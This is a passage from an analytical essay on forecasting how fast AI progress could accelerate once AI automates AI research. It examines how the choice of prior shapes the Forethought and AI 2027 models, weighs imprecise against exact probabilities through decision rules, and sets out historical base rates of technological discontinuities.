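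The final figure is close to the original only because large adjustments happen to cancel. Some have evidence behind them, such as the 9/16, which compares Epoch's nine-month doubling time for efficiency with the 16 months that OpenAI found using a method closer to fixed hardware. Others are mostly judgement, such as the doubling in the first row. Small machine learning experiments suggested a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, so 2 was chosen. Using 1.7 would have made the final median about 1.0 and, with the same threefold margin on either side, the chance that r is above 1 would have been 51 percent. Using 2.5 would have made the median about 1.5 and the chance 68 percent.

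Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that most software progress might come from better data rather than better algorithms, which would change what the original 1.4 measures.

### The same range, described three ways

Suppose everyone agrees that r lies between 0.4 and 3.6 and knows nothing else about it. The chance that r is above 1, which would make progress accelerate at first, still depends on how they describe r. The paper doesn't compare the chances under different descriptions.

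- If r is log-uniform, the chance is log 3.6 / log 9, or 58 percent.
- If r is uniform, it is 2.6/3.2, or 81 percent.
- If 1/r is uniform, it is 33 percent. The quantity 1/r runs from 0.28 to 2.5, and r is above 1 only in the part of that range below 1.

This is Bertrand's paradox again, in a working model. 1/r is a natural quantity to consider because it is the number of times research effort must double to double software once, and it appears in the doubling-time rule.

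The choice also affects the main results. Recently software has doubled about every three months and supplied about half of all AI progress, so a year's worth of overall progress equals eight doublings of software. With the other three inputs at their medians, the rule gives roughly the following:

| r at the start | Progress in the first year |
| --- | --- |
| 0.6 | 1.5 years' worth |
| 1.0 | 3.1 years' worth |
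| 1.2 | 4.4 years' worth |
| 2.4 | 10.3 years' worth |

An r of about 1 is just enough for three years' worth of progress in one year. If r were the only unknown, the chance of that much progress would be close to 33, 58 or 81 percent, depending on the prior. The choice of prior has a smaller effect in the full model, because the other inputs vary too.

Jaynes's argument from units doesn't help us choose among these priors, because r is a pure number and has no units to change. The log-uniform prior does have the advantage of giving the same answer for r and 1/r, as it did for duration and speed. Someone who sees no reason to prefer either quantity might reasonably choose this prior.

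A better reason to use a logarithmic scale is that Davidson and Houlden multiplied several uncertain factors to get their estimate, so their errors multiply too. But this is an argument from knowledge, and it suggests a bell curve on the logarithmic scale rather than a flat line with sharp ends. If 90 percent of such a curve lay between 0.4 and 3.6, the chance that r is above 1 would be 61 percent, so the exact shape of the curve on a logarithmic scale matters little here.

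Davidson and Houlden discuss a related objection in an appendix. In their equations, r is p divided by β, where β measures how quickly software gets harder to improve. The objection is that β is more fundamental than r, so perhaps they should have drawn β at random instead. They reply that their best evidence is about r, which one can estimate by dividing the growth of software by the growth of research effort. That is a good reason to build the model around r, but it doesn't settle which quantity should get the uniform prior, because dividing the same growth rates the other way round gives 1/r. For a fixed p, a uniform prior on β is the same as a uniform prior on 1/r, which gives 33 percent.

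Better measurements would make the choice of prior matter less. Over Epoch's narrower range of 0.8 to 2.4, the three priors give 70, 80 and 88 percent, a spread of 18 percentage points instead of 48.

### The initial speed-up

The initial speed-up gets less attention than r, but it may matter more. Software has supplied only half of recent AI progress, so fitting three years of progress into one year through software alone takes a sixfold speed-up on average, and fitting in ten years takes a twentyfold one. If software progress jumped to its new pace and stayed there, a log-uniform prior from 2 to 32 on the initial speed-up would give a 60 percent chance of at least three years of progress in that year and a 17 percent chance of at least ten.

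These results match the full model's almost exactly, partly by luck, because the acceleration in some runs happens to offset the slowdown in others. Still, the prior on this one input is enough to come close to both main results.

That prior also depends on a choice of scale. With an eightfold speed-up, software doubles in an eighth of the time, so choosing whether to define the prior over the speed-up or over the time per doubling is the same as choosing between speed and duration.

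| Prior on a speed-up of 2 to 32 times | Three years' worth in one year | Ten years' worth in one year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform in time per doubling | 29% | 4% |
| Log-uniform | 60% | 17% |
| Uniform in speed-up | 87% | 40% |

The range comes largely from asking people. In one survey, five researchers estimated how much faster AI progress would go with this many AI colleagues. Their direct estimates of the total imply a 10-fold speed-up of software progress, and their separate estimates of each source of speed-up imply a 28-fold one. Another method, based on how much researchers thought they would slow down with less computing power, gave a 21-fold speed-up, and a simple economic formula gave a 15-fold one.

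All four estimates are above Forethought's median of 8. Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a lower number, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found many of the easy improvements. This is reasonable, but the size of the reduction is a judgement. A range of 4 to 64, centred on 16, would give 85 and 42 percent in the constant-pace calculation, which is about as large a change as switching from a log-uniform prior to a uniform one.

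METR found that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace, which is an early measurement of the speed-up from AI that still works alongside people. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and that it guessed AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Modellers can check their assumptions against this estimate, though it doesn't measure what full automation would do.

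### How much better could software get?

The most speculative input is how much further software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden estimate this in tenfold gains in training efficiency, and count each tenfold gain as a year of progress at the recent pace.

Davidson and Houlden start by comparing AI with people. Training the first AI that can automate AI research might take 10²⁸ operations, while a human brain performs about 10²⁴ in 30 years of learning. They widen this gap of four powers of ten to a range of two to six. Then they estimate how far human learning is from the best possible. People see too little data for the size of their brains, spend much of their time on other things, and often learn from poor material. Brains also have physical constraints that computers don't share, and evolution has probably missed some good designs. Davidson and Houlden put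 a range on each of seven such factors. For example, they give 3 to 30 times for "fundamental improvements" in the brain's learning algorithm and 10 to 100,000 times for the shortage of data.

Multiplying the low ends gives four powers of ten, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. They cut the high end to ten because it seemed extreme and they suspected some double counting. Adding the gap between AI and people brings the total to 6 to 16 powers of ten.

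After Davidson posted the paper on a discussion forum, a reader objected that the model was far more detailed than anyone's knowledge of its inputs. The reader asked why fundamental improvements should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or three million, since known physical limits barely constrain the answer. The reader worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence about how large an intelligence explosion would be.

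Davidson agreed that this factor was especially ungrounded, since it amounted to "all other possible improvements". He also accepted that a much wider range would be reasonable, and that it would put more probability on dramatic explosions. But he thought the paper did contain some evidence about how large an explosion could be. The data on r suggested that r might already be below 1, in which case an explosion wouldn't last long. Ten orders of magnitude is also a lot compared with past efficiency gains in machine learning, and readers could check the reasoning behind several of the seven factors. Even the guesses were some evidence, because they came from interviews with people with relevant expertise, who might have identified no large improvements but identified several.

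The reader's question shows that the top of the range is a choice, but asking "why not three million?" doesn't make three million likely. Davidson's evidence makes some distances more plausible than others without ruling out much larger ones. It determines the number only loosely. For example, when another commenter noticed that the high ends of the seven ranges multiplied to 14 powers of ten, not the 12 given in the paper, Davidson corrected the 12 to 14 but left the final figure at ten.

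Davidson then tested how much this mattered by raising the upper end of the gap beyond human learning from 10 powers of ten to 16, which he thought was too high but reasonable. The chance of three years' worth of progress in one year barely changed. The chance of ten years' worth rose from about 15 percent to roughly 25 percent, and the chance of more than 15 years' worth in four months rose from almost nothing to about 10 percent.

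The two results respond so differently because three years' worth of progress uses up only three powers of ten, and the limit was never closer than six. Ten years' worth needs at least ten, and the limit was closer than that in 40 percent of the original draws and 25 percent of the draws from the wider range. So ignorance about the limits of software matters mainly for forecasting how far an explosion would go, and much less for forecasting whether AI progress speeds up severalfold for a year.

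Uncertainty about the limit also skews the model's results. The limit can't be below the software that people already have but could be far above it, so widening the range mostly adds larger explosions. Progress could instead stall long before any limit, perhaps because further improvements need enormous experiments, which in the model would mean that r falls faster than expected. Davidson and Houlden say that their assumption about how r falls could easily be wrong in either direction, but they use the same formula for it in every run instead of giving it a range.

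They also say that the model underestimates the probability of extreme outcomes in both directions. It leaves out the possibility that superhuman AI discovers a radically new way to make progress, or that present methods stop working soon after AI takes over the research. For example, the model gives zero chance of 30 years' worth of progress in one year, because the limit is never more than 16 years' worth of progress away. Suppose a forecaster gives the model an 80 percent chance of being right, and thinks such a year has a 5 percent chance if the model is wrong. Her forecast is 0.2 × 5 percent, or 1 percent, all of which comes from the catch-all hypothesis that the model is wrong.

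### The inputs behind *AI 2027*

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) used a different method for their *AI 2027* scenario. They divided takeoff into three steps and estimated how long people would need for each one without help from AI or extra computing power. Then they estimated how much faster AI would make the work at the start and end of each step.

| Step | Time people would need: median (80% interval) | Speed-up from AI |
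| --- | --- | --- |
| From matching the best human coders to matching the best AI researchers | 4 years (1.5 to 10), with a separate 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 times |
| From there to vastly better AI research | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 to 250 times |
| From there to superintelligence at every cognitive task | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 to 2,000 times |

Their median for the whole takeoff was about a year, and their 80 percent interval ran from about three months to more than 70 years.

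To get the first row, they listed ways in which an excellent AI coder might fall short as a researcher. They gave a 15 percent chance that it wouldn't fall short, and a 25 percent chance that it would but people could close the gap in about two years with new training tasks. They gave a 30 percent chance that closing the gap would also take more efficient training, and a 30 percent chance that it would take new science, and estimated about five years in either case. This is an example of the partition problem, except that they weighted the cases by judgement instead of treating them as equally likely.

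The time estimates have extremely wide ranges, but each speed-up is a single number. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the separate benefits of AI that matched the best researchers, they got a speed-up of 417 times. They thought this was too high and used 25 instead, based mainly on surveys. If every speed-up were three times too low or too high, the median takeoff would last about four months or three years, respectively. The stated range doesn't include this uncertainty.

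Their figures also imply an r of about 4. They assumed that people would need ten years of research to build an AI as good as a typical researcher at a leading company, and five more to match the best. The extra five years amount to about 0.6 doublings of total effort and would make research about five times as fast, which is 2.3 doublings, and r is 2.3 divided by 0.6. If the last stretch took ten years instead of five, r would be about 2.3. Their central estimate of 4 is above the range of 0.4 to 3.6 that Forethought used four months later. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute the disagreement mainly to the importance they place on qualitatively new abilities, which are hard to measure.

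To estimate how far AI could go beyond human researchers, they borrowed from Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted for days will probably last for days more, and something that has lasted for millennia will probably last for millennia more. By analogy, they suggested that the best possible human researcher might be about as far above today's best as today's best are above their ordinary peers. The answer again depends on the scale. If today's best researcher is three times as productive as an ordinary one, the best possible researcher would be nine times as productive as an ordinary one if the gap is treated as a ratio, and five times if it is treated as a difference. They called the argument highly speculative.

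In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced this model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025) and wrote that it had estimated the old r crudely. The new model focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. With the old median inputs, each doubling of AI's contribution to research took about 30 percent less time than the one before. With the new ones, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before if only better taste drives it, and doublings get faster in only 38 percent of simulations.

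The AI Futures Project attributes the lower chance of a fast takeoff mainly to this new framework. The framework also drew on data about how quickly AI has passed through the human range on various tasks. With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26 percent chance that AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence in under a year. He raised this to 30 percent to allow for things the model left out. Kokotajlo thought that, for now, disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about any particular input's value.

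## Is a range of probabilities a better answer than a single number?

In Forethought's model, the chance that r is above 1 was 33, 58 or 81 percent, depending on the prior. A forecaster who can't justify picking one prior could keep all three and answer "between 33 and 81 percent". Her belief would then be an imprecise probability, which is represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single one.

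The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) suggests thinking of the set as a committee. Each member has an exact credence in every claim, and the committee represents one person's beliefs. A claim's lower probability is the lowest credence any member gives it, and its upper probability is the highest. When evidence comes in, each member updates separately by Bayes' rule.

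Suppose a forecaster gives a fast takeoff a probability between 5 and 60 percent, and judges some new evidence to be three times as probable if takeoff will be slow than if it will be fast. Updating on that evidence lowers the bottom of her range from 5 to 1.7 percent and the top from 60 to 33 percent.

A range can also follow from exact numbers. Suppose a fast takeoff requires both strong feedback from AI to AI research, which a forecaster gives a 70 percent chance, and the absence of serious bottlenecks, which she gives 60 percent. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 42 percent. If she has no idea how they are related, it could be anything from 30 percent, where they overlap as little as possible, to 60 percent, where feedback is always strong when there are no bottlenecks. She would be claiming to know that they are independent if she answered 42 percent.

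### A fair coin and an unknown coin

The usual argument for using a range of probabilities compares two coins. You know the first is fair and know nothing about the bias of the second. If you must give a single number and you apply the principle of indifference, you give heads 50 percent for both coins, although you know much more about the first. With a range, you give heads exactly 50 percent for the first coin and 0 to 100 percent for the second.

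The statistician Peter Walley, who wrote the standard book on the subject in 1991, thought beliefs should be indeterminate when there is little evidence. The philosopher James Joyce took a similar view in 2010. According to Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Joyce thought the principle of indifference had a more basic problem than the choice of partition. The principle gives an exact credence, and any exact credence about the second coin amounts to acting as if we had evidence that we don't have.

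Takeoff may be a harder case than either coin. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How likely is the next object to be toothpaste? We have no statistics on such bags and no symmetry to exploit, and more computing power wouldn't help. Elga finds it natural to answer with a range such as 10 to 80 percent, but goes on to argue that this would be a mistake.

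Defenders of single numbers reply that they can tell the two coins apart by how their credences would change. If you start by treating every bias of the second coin as equally likely, seeing one head raises your credence that the next toss will land heads from 50 to 67 percent. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, one more head raises it only to 50.5 percent. So two forecasters can both say 50 percent even though new evidence would change one forecast much more than the other.

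The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that this doesn't explain why people prefer to bet on the fair coin. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described a version of that preference in 1961. An urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that red is more probable than blue and the second implies the opposite, so no single set of credences fits both. A committee whose members all give red one third, but give blue anything from zero to two thirds, fits both choices if people dislike bets whose odds they don't know. In 2009, Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein proposed instead that people suspect whoever offers the bet of having an advantage over them.

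In principle, a single probability seems good enough for forecasting if the forecaster also says how far various findings would move it. Someone who gives a fast takeoff a 20 percent chance and adds this information has told us most of what a range would. But people usually quote only the 20 percent, so readers can't tell whether it rests on a lot of evidence or hardly any.

Sets of probability functions do have a clear advantage when the problem is the choice of scale. A forecaster with a single probability function can't be evenly undecided about both the duration of takeoff and its speed. The encyclopedia gives a similar pair from climate science, the time that ice stays in a cloud and the rate at which it falls. A forecaster who keeps every probability function treats duration and speed alike, but her interval for a fast takeoff is then 0 to 100 percent.

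### Walley's model

Walley wanted a method that starts close to total ignorance and still learns from data. His imprecise Dirichlet model applies when an event has happened in k of n past cases and we want the probability that it happens in the next one. *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (Bernard 2006) describes it in detail.

An ordinary prior for this problem works like a stock of imaginary earlier cases. If there are s imaginary cases and the event happened in a fraction t of them, the probability that it happens next time is

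(k + st) / (n + s).

Laplace's rule of succession uses s = 2 and t = 1/2. Walley kept s fixed and let t take every value between 0 and 1. The probability then ranges from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s), and the width of that range, s/(n + s), shrinks as the number of cases, n, grows.

Here is what the formula gives for some invented data, with three choices of s:

| Events in past cases | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 10 |
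| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cases at all | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 0 in 40 | 0 to 2.4% | 0 to 4.8% | 0 to 20% |
| 2 in 40 | 4.9 to 7.3% | 4.8 to 9.5% | 4 to 24% |
| 20 in 400 | 5.0 to 5.2% | 5.0 to 5.5% | 4.9 to 7.3% |

The model also avoids the partition problem. Walley's example was a bag of coloured marbles from which six draws produce blue, green, blue, blue, green and red. With a flat prior, the chance that the next marble is red is 25 percent if the categories are "red" and "not red", but 12 percent if they are the eleven basic colour words of English. In a software exercise based on Walley's paper, Lee gets an interval of 12.5 to 37.5 percent with s at 2. Once s is fixed, the interval depends only on the number of red marbles and the number of draws, not on how many other colours are listed.

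The choice of s matters a great deal. Walley suggested a value between 1 and 2, according to *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009). Bernard explains that as s approaches zero, the interval shrinks to the observed frequency, so one success in one trial implies certain success, and that if s can be arbitrarily large, no amount of data narrows the interval.

*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) found that a value of 2 for s may be too low for events that nobody has seen. The paper deals with single causes that disable several safety components at once. With s at 2, forty cases without such an event bring its upper probability below 5 percent. The paper recommends using a range of values for s as well, because larger values make the upper probability fall more slowly. Nobody has seen an AI takeoff,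 so a forecaster who counts past cases will often find zero takeoffs among them.

The model also assumes that the cases are a random sample from the same population as the next one. Shaking the bag can ensure this for marbles, but a forecaster has to defend the assumption for AI, and no value of s accounts for the possibility that it is false.

More surprisingly, even rare errors in the data can return the interval to 0 to 100 percent, as *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance* (Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues, 2009) shows. Walley's set includes priors that make it almost certain the event never happens. If the records are perfect, a single recorded event refutes those priors. But if each record has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, someone certain enough that the event never happens can dismiss both of the events in "2 in 40" as errors, and someone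 certain enough that it always happens can dismiss the other 38 cases. Piatti and colleagues conclude that statisticians can't realistically start from so little prior knowledge, even if the chance of an error is tiny. The result applies directly to any count of sudden jumps in the history of technology, because what counts as a jump is partly a matter of judgement.

### Evidence that widens the interval

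Evidence can widen a probability interval as well as narrow it, an effect statisticians call dilation. Roger White's 2010 example has become the standard one.

Suppose your credence in a fast takeoff is 5 to 60 percent. Someone who knows the answer paints over both sides of a fair coin so that you can't tell which is heads. She writes the true answer, "fast" or "slow", on the heads side and the false one on the tails side, then tosses the coin. Before you see how it lands, your credence in heads is exactly 50 percent.

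The coin lands with "fast" facing up. The true word is on the heads side, so the coin has landed heads if takeoff will be fast and tails if it will be slow. Your credence in heads must now equal your credence in a fast takeoff, which ranges from 5 to 60 percent. If "slow" had come up, your credence in heads would have ranged from 40 to 95 percent. Before the toss, your credence in heads was exactly 50 percent, and either result would have replaced it with a range.

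White thought this showed a problem with imprecise credences. If you start with an interval of 0 to 100 percent, your credence in heads becomes 0 to 100 percent whichever word you see. Under Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, your present credences should match the ones you expect to have later, so if you know you will soon be at 0 to 100 percent, you should be there already. But 50 percent is obviously the right credence in heads for a fair coin that hasn't been tossed.

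One reply is that each member of the committee obeys the principle. A member who gives a fast takeoff 20 percent will move to 20 percent for heads if "fast" comes up and to 80 percent if "slow" does, and these average to 50. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that the two later states differ even if both produce the interval 0 to 100 percent, because in one every member is certain that "fast" came up, and in the other that it didn't. But Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that supporters of Joyce's view must either give a compelling reason to reject the principle or accept that the right credences in White's case are precise.

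Dilation looks less strange in a realistic example. Suppose a forecaster gives fast takeoff a probability of exactly 20 percent and is waiting for the result of an experiment. According to one theory of AI progress, a positive result has an 80 percent chance if takeoff will be fast and a 20 percent chance if it won't. A rival theory reverses those two figures. A positive result would move her to 50 percent under the first theory and 6 percent under the second, and a negative result would do the opposite. Since she can't say how likely either theory is, she ends up with an interval of 6 to 50 percent whichever result she sees.

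That widening seems reasonable, because the result raised a question she can't answer. But it means the width of an interval is a poor measure of how much evidence is behind it. An interval can be wide because there is no evidence, or because two good sources disagree.

### Evidence that changes nothing

The objection from belief inertia is more serious for the argument from ignorance. Someone who starts with the widest possible interval can never narrow it.

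Suppose a forecaster's range includes every credence in a fast takeoff between 0 and 100 percent, and she then gets evidence that is 1,000 times as probable if takeoff will be fast as if it won't. Updating on this evidence raises a credence of 10 percent to 99 percent, but it also raises a credence of about 1 in 9,000 to 10 percent, and one of 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. Some lower credence rises to each value in the range, so the range doesn't change.

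Joyce accepted this. He wrote that "you cannot learn anything in cases of pronounced ignorance", because learning requires some prior view about what the data would mean. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concluded in 2013 that this state of belief is never legitimate.

Vallinder argues that Joyce can't confine the problem to a few odd cases. If people must keep every credence function compatible with their evidence, they have to start with a range of 0 to 100 percent for almost everything. They would then keep that range unless their evidence logically settled the matter, which would make ordinary scientific inference impossible.

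Vallinder proves that ruling out extreme starting probabilities isn't enough to make the range narrow with evidence, because some priors can have so much weight that they barely respond to data. Suppose every prior for a coin of unknown bias must start between 20 and 80 percent. A prior that starts at 80 percent, with the weight of a million tosses, is still at 79.97 percent after 500 heads in 1,000 actual tosses. Walley's model restores learning by limiting the weight of each prior. With s at 2, no prior counts for more than two tosses, and the same data narrow the range to between 49.9 and 50.1 percent.

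Limits on the starting credences in a fast takeoff help a forecaster learn from evidence if the members of the set agree about how strong each piece of evidence is. Suppose some evidence is 100 times as probable if takeoff is fast as if it is not. An interval of 5 to 60 percent becomes 84 to 99 percent. An interval of 0.1 to 90 percent becomes 9 to 99.9 percent, which is still very wide. How much the forecaster can learn therefore depends heavily on where she put the limits.

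A forecaster who starts from ignorance has no basis for choosing the limits of her range. Vallinder presents this as a dilemma. Joyce rejected exact credences because they go beyond the evidence, but any restriction on a set of credences that makes learning possible also goes beyond the evidence. If that is acceptable for a set, it is harder to see why it is unacceptable for a single credence. Vallinder suggests letting people choose how far beyond the evidence to go, so a cautious forecaster could use a wider interval than a bolder one. Another of his suggestions is to give each credence in the set a weight and change the weights as evidence comes in.

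Others are more optimistic. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that belief inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. Moss (2020), in *Global Constraints on Imprecise Credences*, proposes addressing both inertia and the reflection problem with conditions on the set of probability functions as a whole instead of on each member. These proposals may show that a forecaster who starts with a sensible set can learn from evidence, but someone forecasting takeoff still has to decide which set is sensible.

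If a single number is too precise, endpoints of exactly 5 and 60 percent may be too. A forecaster could respond by assigning probabilities to the members of the set, but she could then use those probabilities to average the members, and equal weights on 5 and 60 would return her to a single credence of 32.5 percent. The Stanford Encyclopedia defends using a set on practical grounds, because a set is more accurate than a single number and simpler than a set of sets, and a model of belief should be only as complicated as the problem requires.

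An argument from ignorance doesn't make an interval easier to defend than a single number. "Nobody knows how intelligence works" supports at most a range of 0 to 100 percent, which doesn't make a fast takeoff any more likely than a slow one. A forecaster who says "at least 5 percent" is making a claim about AI research and needs a reason for that lower bound.

### Two bets

Elga's argument for exact credences concerns what people do with them. Somebody offers you two bets, one straight after the other, and tells you about both in advance:

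- Bet A: you lose $10 if takeoff is fast and win $15 if it isn't.
- Bet B: you win $15 if takeoff is fast and lose $10 if it isn't.

Accepting both bets gains you $5 whatever happens, so refusing both would be foolish. Nobody with an exact credence would refuse both. Bet A is worth taking if your credence is below 60 percent and bet B if it is above 40 percent, and every number meets at least one of these conditions.

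Now suppose your credence is 10 to 80 percent. The expected value of bet A runs from a gain of $12.50 to a loss of $5, so it seems reasonable to refuse it. Bet B runs from a loss of $7.50 to a gain of $10, so it seems reasonable to refuse that too. But by refusing both, you give up the $5 you were guaranteed to win by taking both.

Elga considers ways to prevent this. You could bet as if your credence were the midpoint, 45 percent, but then you might as well have had that credence all along. You could drop the committee members who disagree with each choice you make, but that would be like becoming more confident of rain because you had put on a raincoat, even though your choice of coat isn't evidence about the weather. You could also plan to accept bet B if you refuse bet A. But bet B offers the same payoffs whether or not you were ever offered bet A, and Elga asks why someone who cares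 only about money should treat it differently.

Chandler soon argued, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, that Elga hadn't established his conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Chandler, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich each pointed to a decision rule for imprecise credences that does forbid refusing both bets, and Elga acknowledged this in an erratum. Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele replied that following the same rule leads to odd choices in other problems. They also thought a rule could acceptably permit refusing both bets, as long as it didn't require doing so.

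Elga's argument is better as a warning about sequences of decisions than as a proof that credences must be exact. A government might refuse to pay for measures that help only if takeoff is fast, because it might be slow, and then refuse to pay for measures that help only if takeoff is slow, because it might be fast. If paying for both would have been worthwhile in either case, the government should have considered them together. Someone who compares all four combinations of accepting and refusing Elga's two bets can see that taking both is better than taking neither, according to every member of the committee.

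### Deciding whether to prepare

Suppose preparing for a fast takeoff uses 1 unit of resources and prevents a loss of 10 units if one happens. Someone who assigns a fast takeoff an exact probability should prepare if that probability is above 10 percent, because the expected loss prevented is then more than 1 unit.

With an interval, the answer depends on the decision rule. Maximality rejects an option only if the same alternative has a better expected result at every probability in the interval. Maximin chooses the option whose worst expected result across the interval is least bad. For an interval of 5 to 60 percent, the expected loss without preparation ranges from 0.5 to 6, while preparing brings a certain loss of 1. Preparing is worse at 5 percent but better at 60 percent, so maximality rejects neither option. Maximin recommends preparing because a loss of 1 is smaller than the worst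 expected loss of 6.

| Credence in a fast takeoff | Maximality | Maximin | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 8% | Don't prepare | Don't prepare | Don't prepare |
| 5 to 12% | No verdict | Prepare | Don't prepare |
| 5 to 60% | No verdict | Prepare | Prepare |
| 12 to 60% | Prepare | Prepare | Prepare |
| 0 to 100% | No verdict | Prepare | Prepare |

When the whole interval is on one side of 10 percent, the rules agree, however wide it is. A forecaster with an interval of 12 to 60 percent therefore has a clearer answer than one with 9 to 11 percent, even though her forecast is far less precise.

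Having no verdict is different from judging the options equally good, because any small cut in cost would break a tie. With an interval of 5 to 60 percent, cutting the cost of preparation from 1 to 0.9 doesn't produce a verdict, because preparing still isn't worth it at 5 percent. The cost would have to fall below 0.5 for preparing to be worth it across the whole interval. Meanwhile, a government that puts off the decision remains unprepared, so it still needs some way to choose.

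Maximin always gives an answer, or at worst a tie, but in this example the answer depends only on the top of the interval. The top depends in turn on s, the number of imaginary cases that Walley's model adds to the data. With 2 events in 40 cases and s set to 2, the interval is 4.8 to 9.5 percent, and the maximin choice is not to prepare. With s set to 3, the top rises to 11.6 percent, and the maximin choice is to prepare.

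Preparing for the fast case is not always the maximin choice, either. Suppose hasty preparation causes a loss of 1 whatever happens, and a further loss of 8 if takeoff turns out to be slow, perhaps because it locks in bad rules. If the probability of fast takeoff is between 5 and 60 percent, the worst expected loss from preparing is now 8.6 and the worst from doing nothing is still 6, so the maximin choice is to do nothing. Someone with an exact credence in fast takeoff would prepare only if it were above 50 percent.

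Anthony DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, defends imprecision for forecasts about the distant future, where side effects like this are hardest to estimate. If it is sometimes indeterminate whether one outcome is more likely than another, less likely or exactly as likely, he argues, we might be clueless about how our decisions affect the long-term future. Preparing for a fast takeoff could easily be one of those decisions. The money spent and the losses averted in the first few years may be clear enough for every member of the committee to approve. But if we also count effects over centuries, some members may expect great benefits and others great harm, and then maximality doesn't settle whether to prepare.

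That is a real drawback of imprecision, though DiGiovanni would say it reflects our actual position. Someone who uses a single probability gets an answer in such cases, but when the long-run effects are large, the answer may depend entirely on the third decimal place of a probability she can't justify even to one decimal place.

### Do exact forecasts do better?

Some evidence suggests that exact numbers are worth having. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts from a large geopolitical tournament into coarser categories, including ones that correspond to the verbal phrases intelligence analysts use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and the loss wasn't confined to extreme probabilities or to questions about the near future.

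Rounding makes forecasts less accurate. Tournaments often measure accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If events of some kind happen 5 percent of the time, a forecaster who says 5 percent averages 0.0475. One who rounds this to 10 percent averages 0.05, because rounding adds the square of the 5-point error. One who says 30 percent averages 0.11, more than twice the score of the forecaster who says 5 percent.

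But rounding reduces accuracy only if the digits it removes contained information. If a forecaster's choice between 17 and 22 percent depends mostly on mood, rounding both to 20 should not reduce accuracy on average. Friedman and colleagues could check this because the tournament had many questions with known answers. Forecasters who had predicted many elections and conflicts had a chance to learn the practical difference between 17 and 22 percent. Nobody has had that practice with AI takeoffs, and we couldn't judge from the one takeoff that might happen whether 17 was a better forecast than 22.

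The study also compared exact numbers with rounded ones, not with ranges. A credence of 5 to 60 percent isn't a rounded version of 30 percent, and a tournament would have trouble scoring it. Under the Brier score, a forecaster expects to do best by reporting her true credence, and a scoring rule with this property is called strictly proper. In *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016) build on a proof that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities to argue that Joyce can't hold both that credences are rational because of their accuracy and that they should be imprecise.

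This is a serious gap in the theory, since it leaves no agreed way to judge whether someone's intervals are any good. It is less of a problem when a forecaster uses an interval to show how much her answer depends on assumptions she can't justify, because other people can still examine those assumptions one at a time.

The tournament evidence applies best to the parts of a takeoff forecast that can be checked soon. A forecaster can give an exact probability that the length of software tasks AI can complete will double within six months, then see whether it does. After enough questions of that kind, she can learn whether her exact probabilities are more accurate than rounded ones. She has no such record for what happens after AI passes human level, so it is more honest to give a range there, provided she can explain both ends of it.

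## What can past technologies tell us without a theory of intelligence?

A forecaster can count how often other technologies have advanced suddenly and use that base rate as the starting probability for a sudden jump in AI, instead of deriving one from ignorance. This doesn't require knowing how intelligence works, but she has to decide which technologies to count.

### Ten large jumps

People in this debate usually cite the count in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which Katja Grace and three colleagues, including Daniel Kokotajlo, expanded until 2020. They examined 38 trends in 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they began with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, which they gathered by offering a bounty, asking on Facebook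 and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They still had about fifty left to look into.

They measured the size of a jump by calculating how long the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress, then subtracting the time that had actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago, had been rising by 2 a year, and now stands at 800. It made 100 years of progress at the earlier rate in five years, which is a 95-year discontinuity. They called a discontinuity "large" if it was at least 100 years, and "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

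Ten events produced large, robust discontinuities in 12 of the 38 trends. They include the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, and nuclear weapons. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half to twice the power of TNT by weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a discontinuity of roughly 7,000 years. The two AI trends in the set, chess ratings and errors in image recognition, had no discontinuity of ten years or more.

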